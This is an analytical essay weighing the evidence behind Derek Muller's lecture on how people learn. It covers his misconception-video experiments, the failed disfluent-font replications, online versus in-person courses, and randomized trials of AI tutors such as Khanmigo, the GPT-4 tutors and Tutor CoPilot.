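The reported effect sizes, compared with the exposition, are 0.79 for the refutation and 0.83 for the dialogue. The second figure is the difference of 3.00 marks divided by 3.62, the average of the two standard deviations. A fairer comparison for the dialogue is with the extended exposition, which took just as long to watch. The same calculation then gives an effect of about 0.57, which is still large for eleven minutes of video.

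These effects may look larger than they would in other studies because the researchers divided by the spread of the gains. Most studies divide by the spread of the scores, which was probably much wider here because the students ranged from beginners to high achievers. The researchers also tested everyone right after the video, so we don't know how much the students remembered a month later. Of the 678 students who took part, only 364 remained in the analysis after the researchers removed those who didn't finish, watched more than one video, rushed the tests or already knew almost everything. The four groups ended up about the same size, which makes it less likely that one video drove away more of the weaker students than the others did.

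In further work, Muller asked students to rate their mental effort, and those who watched the misconception videos reported more of it. This supports his idea that the videos work by making people think. But in one group that hadn't taken a test beforehand, the advantage of these videos vanished. A single group can't settle why, but perhaps the test primes students by making them commit to wrong answers, which they then hear corrected. If so, the result may not carry over to people who come across a video on YouTube without having taken a test.

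The experiments show that one video can teach much more than another, which strengthens Muller's claim that design matters more than the medium. The effect of design isn't always this large, and a small experiment published in a Frontiers journal in 2025 found no effect.

### The case for effort

By 2025 Muller had a fuller explanation of why thinking matters. He borrowed two terms from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman: System 1, which is fast and automatic, and System 2, which is slow and takes effort. System 2 depends on working memory, which holds only about four new things at once. People get around this limit by chunking, which means treating several pieces of information as one. For example, someone who reads the digits 1, 9, 4 and 5 as the year 1945 has to hold only one thing in working memory instead of four.

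Muller's main evidence is a chess study. Players looked at a position from a real game for five seconds and then rebuilt it from memory. A beginner placed about 4 pieces correctly and a master about 16. When the researchers scattered the pieces at random, the master did no better than the beginner. Muller concludes that there is no general thinking skill and that experts rely on a huge store of patterns built up through effortful practice.

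The original experiment, by William Chase and Herbert Simon in 1973, had only three players. Later studies confirmed the main result, although Fernand Gobet and Simon found in 1996 that stronger players keep a small advantage even on random boards. The study is good evidence that expert memory is specialized, but weaker evidence on whether people can learn to reason better in general, which is the question Papert's Logo was about.

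Muller recommends giving beginners a lot of help and then removing it gradually. A student first studies a solved problem, then finishes a nearly solved one, then a half-solved one, and finally solves one alone. This keeps the load manageable while leaving the student more to do each time. It also fits a finding cited by Muller and colleagues that guidance useful to novices can hold back more experienced learners.

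Cognitive load theory separates useful effort, which builds understanding, from wasted effort, such as struggling with a confusing diagram. Muller and colleagues inferred that the extra effort their videos required was useful because the students learned more. But if we can tell the two apart only from test results, the theory can't predict which lessons will work. Ratings of mental effort don't solve this, because they measure only how hard people worked.

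The lecture contains a clear example of the problem. Muller described a test of three questions with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. He said that about 90 percent of people get at least one question wrong, but that the error rate fell to 35 percent when researchers printed the test in a hard-to-read font. He suggested that the bad print had prompted people to use System 2.

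This result comes from a 2007 experiment with 40 Princeton students, and it hasn't held up. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) combined that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, covering 7,367 people in all. They averaged 1.43 correct answers with the normal font and 1.42 with the difficult one. Only the original experiment found a significant benefit.

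Even there, the font didn't help with the bat-and-ball question. The whole benefit came from a question about machines making widgets, which 16 of 20 students answered correctly in the difficult font and only 4 of 20 in the normal one. In a larger sample of Princeton students, half got it right, so the original comparison group seems to have done unusually badly by chance. Meyer and colleagues thought that difficult fonts might still help people remember what they read, but *Recognition of Studied Words in Perceptual Disfluent Sans Forgetica Font* describes a later meta-analysis of 25 articles that found no effect on recall either.

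Ten years after this correction, Muller was wrong to present the font result as established, but his broader account doesn't depend on it. The failed replications suggest only that making a task unpleasant doesn't by itself make people think harder about it. Unlike a bad font, a tutor who asks why the ball doesn't stay in the air gives the student something specific to think about.

### What does a teacher add?

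In the lecture, Muller compares teachers to personal trainers. The world is full of heavy objects, he says, "and yet most people are not ripped". Similarly, he argues, most people with access to books won't learn much from them alone. He again offers no studies, but several economists have tested part of his claim about teachers by randomly assigning university students to online or in-person versions of the same course.

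David Figlio, Mark Rush and Lu Yin (2013) had some students in an economics course attend lectures live and others watch them online. The live group did slightly better overall, and the difference was clearest among Hispanic students, men and students with lower grades. William Alpert, Kenneth Couch and Oskar Harmon (2016) found that students in a fully online economics course scored 5 to 10 points lower on the final exam than those who met in person. At the US Military Academy at West Point, Michael Kofoed and colleagues randomly assigned 551 students to online or in-person economics classes during the pandemic, and the online students' final grades were about 0.2 standard deviations lower. The gap was largest among the weakest students. Online students said they had more trouble concentrating and felt less connected to their instructors and classmates.

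These results support Muller and count against a strict reading of the equivalence principle, since the content was largely the same. But the differences are modest, and they shrink when students keep some contact with a teacher. Alpert and his colleagues found no significant loss in a blended version of their course with less class time. William Bowen and colleagues (2014) compared ordinary statistics courses at six public university campuses with a version that combined software with about one hour of class a week. Students in the two versions passed at similar rates and got similar scores. For college students, some contact with a teacher seems to matter more than the number of hours, though younger children may well need more.

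Research on schools shows that a child's teacher matters a great deal. Raj Chetty, John Friedman and Jonah Rockoff (2014) followed more than a million American children into adulthood. They estimated that a year with a teacher one standard deviation better than average at raising test scores increases pupils' scores by a little over 0.1 standard deviations and their later earnings by about 1 percent. But the study compares teachers with each other, and a teacher might be better simply because they explain things more clearly, which a video could copy.

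A study by Kirabo Jackson (2018) comes closer to testing Muller's point. He found that some ninth-grade teachers improve pupils' attendance, behavior and grades without raising their test scores much, and that these effects are a better predictor of who will finish high school than a teacher's effect on test scores. This looks much more like a trainer's work than a lecturer's. Nobody has shown that only a human could do it, but none of the technologies on Muller's list was designed to do it.

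Muller's own experiment is also evidence on this question. His students worked at a computer with no teacher or classmates, and those who watched the dialogue still gained almost five marks in about eleven minutes. Watching a social interaction was apparently enough to teach them something. Muller and colleagues thought video could even succeed where some teachers struggle, because many teachers avoid difficult discussions of misconceptions when they are short of time or unsure of the physics.

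But these students got a course mark for opening the website, and 116 of the 678 still didn't complete the final test. The researchers also wrote that such videos are not a complete solution and that students need to discuss the ideas with each other and with teachers. The scores support this view, since the median after the videos was only 23 percent among the students who had studied the least physics before.

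## Does the argument hold for AI in schools?

Muller gave his Perimeter lecture on 7 April 2025, at the end of a week of workshops on AI and physics, according to the Perimeter Institute. He admitted at the start that he had wanted to "shoehorn AI into this talk a little bit", and most of the talk is about how people learn. In the part on AI, he responds to *Brave New Words* (2024), in which Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, predicts that AI will revolutionize education. Muller showed a clip of an AI tutor helping Khan's son find the hypotenuse of a triangle. He was impressed, but said that film must have seemed just as magical in Edison's day.

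### What Muller expects from AI

Muller thinks AI can help most by giving quick feedback. Tennis players see at once whether a shot is in, while a student who makes a mistake in algebra homework may not hear about it for days. An AI tutor can shorten that wait, give hints, or ask a student fifty questions about a period of Canadian history.

Muller fears that AI "allows you to do the work without doing the work". He wonders whether his four children will ever write a hundred essays if a machine can do it for them. Earlier in the lecture, when discussing how much guidance students need, he pointed out that people who follow a GPS around a strange city can't find their own way back. His fear about AI follows from his view that effortful thinking builds knowledge. If he is right, the same AI model should help students who practice with it and harm those who use it to avoid practice, a prediction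 we can test.

Muller ended by saying "none of these technologies are ever going to revolutionize education", for the same social reasons he gave in 2014. He was more flexible when the audience asked questions. He saw no harm in using AI instead of a book to look things up. He compared AI to the calculators his school allowed in one part of an exam and banned in another, and thought younger children would need to spend hours writing in class without AI. He also agreed that the internet has been "huge" for people who learn independently, which is more than he said about access in 2014.

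One person asked whether befriending a humanlike AI would count as social interaction. Muller called this an amazing question and said that a tutor who felt like a real person might be very powerful. This is a significant concession, because his claim that no technology will ever revolutionize education depends on machines being unable to do the social part of teaching.

### Khan's forecast

In a 2023 TED talk, Khan said AI was about to bring "probably the biggest positive transformation that education has ever seen", by giving every student a personal tutor. Khan Academy had early access to OpenAI's GPT-4 model and used it to build Khanmigo, a chatbot that asks guiding questions and is supposed to withhold answers.

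By the spring of 2026 Khan was more cautious. "For a lot of students, it was a non-event," he told Chalkbeat, in a story the Miami Herald also ran as *Khan Academy's founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*. He compared it to sitting at the back of a classroom and waiting for students to come to him for help, which most wouldn't do. Kristen DiCerbo, Khan Academy's chief learning officer, said that the AI can respond only to what students ask, and that they aren't good at asking. A geometry teacher in Indiana who tried Khanmigo early on stopped using it. Her students found it frustrating because it sometimes made mistakes and wouldn't tell them the answer.

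Khan rejected the conclusion that AI tutoring had failed. In *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, he wrote that he had been talking about the first version, and that Khan Academy had since built the tutor into its practice problems, where it asks students to explain their answers. His case for AI is reasonable. A teacher with 30 students can't catch every mistake as it happens, and if the software catches some of them, the teacher has more time to encourage a struggling student. Khan also argues that rich families will always find tutors, so banning AI in schools would mostly hurt everyone else. None of this requires replacing teachers, and Khan told Chalkbeat that "our biggest lever is really investing in the human systems", a view consistent with Muller's.

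Muller extended the 2014 video's list of failures to AI. A teacher in residence at the Perimeter Institute said that the lecture had made "powerful waves across the teaching community", although she was speaking for the host. Other writers have made the same historical argument against Khan. Audrey Watters, who writes about the history of educational technology, complained in Second Breakfast's *And I Would Have Gotten Away With It Too* that people who promote such tools seldom reflect on earlier failures. The essayist Freddie deBoer pointed out that Khan once predicted a revolution from his videos (deBoer, *sal khan sure is shameless*). Both had followed Khan for about a decade, so they didn't need Muller to give them the idea. deBoer's point is a good reason to distrust Khan's forecasts, but the failure of videos is weak evidence that a program that can reply to a student will also fail.

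### Is tutoring worth two standard deviations?

When Muller said that a humanlike tutor might be powerful, he cited the "two sigma effect", the claim that students with a personal tutor score two standard deviations higher than everyone else. The claim comes from a 1984 paper by the psychologist Benjamin Bloom, whose research Khan also used in his TED talk. If the claim were right, the average tutored student would do better than about 98 percent of students in an ordinary class.

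Bloom relied mainly on experiments by two of his doctoral students, which lasted only a few weeks. The tutored students also had to pass regular tests before moving on, and got extra help if they failed. Students in a full-sized class who followed a similar rule gained about one standard deviation, so tutoring itself may account for only half the effect.

Later estimates are much lower. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports that reviews of randomized trials put the average effect of tutoring at about 0.3 standard deviations. This would move an average student ahead of about 62 percent of the comparison group, which is still a lot for a school program. In a 2011 review, Kurt VanLehn found a larger effect of 0.79 for human tutors, and nearly the same effect, 0.76, for software that checked each step of a student's work. That software could hardly hold a conversation, so much of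 the benefit of a tutor may come from quick correction.

The two-sigma claim also fits badly with the rest of Muller's lecture. He said being in a room with a teacher and other learners may already be "the best thing", and that education might be close to optimal. If tutoring added two standard deviations, ordinary classrooms would be far from optimal. The lower figure supports his argument better and is a more realistic target for AI tutors.

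### AI can hold a conversation

The strongest objection to applying Muller's history to AI is that film, radio and television could not answer a student. In his 2008 thesis, Muller assumed that multimedia "cannot act as a competent dialogue partner", so his students could only watch someone else talk to a tutor. A language model can talk with each student and respond to that student's own mistakes.

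This removes one of Muller's reasons for expecting the next technology to be like the last. But his filmed dialogue brought up misconceptions whether or not the viewer thought to ask about them, which Khanmigo did not do at first. A student who believes that a force keeps the ball rising doesn't know there is anything to ask about. Whether conversation helps in practice depends on what students learn when they use an AI tutor and whether they use it when nobody makes them.

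### What do students learn when they use it?

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested Muller's fear almost directly. They randomly assigned nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school to practice math in one of three ways over four 90-minute sessions. One group had only their books and notes. Another could also use GPT-4 through an ordinary chat window. The third had a GPT-4 tutor that was given the correct solutions and instructed to give hints. During practice, the students with ordinary GPT-4 scored 48 percent higher than those without AI, and the students with the tutor scored 127 percent higher. On a later exam taken without AI, the students who had used ordinary GPT-4 scored 17 percent lower than those who had practiced without AI, and the students who had used the tutor scored about the same as those who had practiced without AI.

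The 17 percent loss supports Muller, and so does the finding that the size of the gains during practice was a poor guide to learning. The difference between the groups came from how the researchers had set up the software. Ma (2026), in *How AI turbocharges your learning*, takes the trial as evidence that AI amplifies whatever habits a student brings to it, but the researchers assigned students at random, so the groups should have had similar habits. It is less clear why the tutor didn't help. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, suggest that students may have lost interest once they realized it wouldn't give them answers.

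The most impressive result for AI comes from a Harvard study by Gregory Kestin and colleagues (2025), in which 194 physics students took one lesson in class and another with a GPT-4 tutor. Some students took each lesson in class while others took it with the tutor. The class was a strong comparison because an experienced instructor had students solve problems together instead of listening to a lecture. Even so, students learned about twice as much with the tutor, typically in less time, and said they felt more motivated.

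This result counts directly against Muller's suggestion that a room full of learners is the best we can do. But the students were at Harvard and doing required work, the tutor had step-by-step solutions from the instructors, and the test came immediately after each lesson. Two lessons are also too few to show whether students would still use the tutor in the tenth week.

In the World Bank's six-week program in Nigeria, Martín De Simone and colleagues (2025) randomly offered secondary students after-school English sessions with Microsoft Copilot, which ran on GPT-4, while a teacher guided them. Their English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations compared with students who weren't offered the sessions. The comparison group got no extra lessons, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the AI and how much from additional hours of English with a teacher.

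*Tutor CoPilot* (Wang et al., 2025) used GPT-4 to help human tutors instead. About 900 tutors worked online with 1,800 American schoolchildren over two months, and half of the tutors, chosen at random, could get suggestions about what to say next. Students of the tutors with this option were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and the weakest tutors' students gained the most. The tutors with suggestions also asked more guiding questions and gave away fewer answers, which is what Muller would recommend.

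A more recent British trial compared an AI tutoring platform called Medly with students' usual revision for GCSE science exams, which pupils in England take at about 16. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports an advantage of 0.33 standard deviations for the students assigned to Medly. But only 644 of the 929 students who took the first test also took the last one, and a larger share of the comparison group dropped out, which could have biased the result in either direction.

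GPT-4 came out in 2023, and current models are far stronger. Bastani and colleagues found that ordinary GPT-4 answered their practice problems correctly only about half the time, and today's models would rarely get them wrong. A better model should make a better tutor, but it also does homework more reliably, so students have even less reason to work out answers themselves. Progress in AI may therefore not reduce the harm Bastani and colleagues found.

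### Do students use it?

Until 2026 there was almost no good evidence about AI from ordinary American schools. Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) searched more than 800 papers for *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* and found only 20 with strong causal evidence. None of the 20 measured the effects of AI on students in American schools.

Oreopoulos and Low then published a two-year trial of Khanmigo in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. In each school, they randomly chose one or two grades in which students who were behind in math would use Khan Academy with Khanmigo during their daily remedial sessions. The other grades carried on as usual, often with other math software. The students with Khanmigo practiced for about 30 minutes a week and gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations more over a school year, similar to what researchers had found for Khan Academy without AI.

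Ninety-six percent of the students sent the tutor at least one message, but the typical student wrote to it on about one practice day in three. Even in exercise sessions that included a mistake, the typical student messaged the tutor just 17 percent of the time. The researchers also classified the messages students sent while doing math exercises in the second year.

| Kind of message | Share | Example |
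|---|---|---|
| Bare answer to the tutor's question | 39.4% | "10, 6" |
| Click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% | "Help me check my answer" |
| Question or step of reasoning | 14.5% | "what is perpendicular?" |
| Minimal effort | 12.6% | "idk" |
| Off-task | 9.3% | "say a joke" |

These students had free software, time set aside to use it and a teacher in the room, and most still didn't ask for help. Muller's comparison with the gym predicted this well. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically, and the researchers found no detectable change in how much students used it. The redesign Khan describes goes further, but schools got it only after the trial ended.

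In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan agreed that use was low but argued that the real effect was 0.14. The researchers got this figure by scaling up the second-year effect on all assigned students, 0.084, because only about 61 percent of those students were still in the program at any given time. Khan wrote, incorrectly, that they had isolated the students who stayed in remedial math for the whole second year. The scaling assumes that students stopped benefiting once they left, so 0.14 is too high if they kept some of the benefit.

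The trial can't show that the AI tutor was useless, because students used it too little and the comparison groups had different software. Each hour of practice was worth about 0.007 standard deviations. At that rate, students would need about 40 hours to match the average human tutoring program, but they averaged about 11 in the second year.

### Can software or a teacher make them?

Khan Academy's experiments show how hard it is to design around this problem. *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues, 2026) describes a change that made Khanmigo give away final answers about 85 percent less often. The same change reduced students' active engagement by 18 percent, apparently because students who didn't get the answer kept asking for it. According to the paper, Khanmigo uses OpenAI's o3-mini, among other models, to solve the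 math problems that students bring to it. That model dates from early 2025, so it was well behind the best ones when the paper came out.

A second Tennessee experiment better isolated the effect of the AI. In March 2026, Oreopoulos and colleagues gave more than 6,000 middle school students one class session with a math program called NUMI, and randomly assigned some of them a version with an AI tutor. They also required some students to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on, so that getting one answer from the tutor wouldn't be enough.

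With AI, students attempted fewer questions but recovered from mistakes in fewer tries. A week later, among students who had to get three questions right in a row, those who had AI scored about 3 percentage points higher on a question of the first type they had practiced. That difference was only marginally significant, and the groups did not differ on the matching question from a topic they hadn't practiced. This is weak evidence of a small benefit, but it's about as much as one could expect from a single lesson.

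Teachers can also get students to use a tutor. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, reports on Goblins, a math website that 6,000 middle schoolers in Arizona could use during the 2025–26 school year. Teachers chose the problems, and students could talk aloud to a cartoon version of their own teacher. Half of the students solved at least two problems a week, and they scored 0.11 standard deviations higher at the end of the year than similar students who used it less, though they may have been more motivated. Even with teachers assigning the work, only 6 percent of students used the site for half an hour a week.

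The same researcher, Jing Liu of the University of Maryland, randomly chose 15 of 30 professors to add an AI assistant to their courses in fall 2025. Barshay reports that the assistant reduced students' engagement and lowered their grades. AI can also cause problems when only the teacher uses it. FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds* describes a randomized trial in which students felt less motivated if their teachers had an AI assistant, and the students of weaker teachers also got lower exam scores. *Tutor CoPilot*, by contrast, helped weaker tutors most, so it probably matters whether the AI helps a teacher respond to a student or does part of the teacher's work.

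A British trial by Google DeepMind and the math platform Eedi came closest to testing Muller's idea of a tutor who feels human. As Oreopoulos and Low describe it, when a student's answer revealed a misconception, the platform opened a chat with a tutor presented as a person. In some sessions, an AI wrote the messages and an expert checked each one before sending it. Students did at least as well in these sessions as with a human tutor alone. They didn't have to ask for help, and unlike Khanmigo's users, who knew they were talking to an AI, they had good reason to think a person was waiting for their answer.
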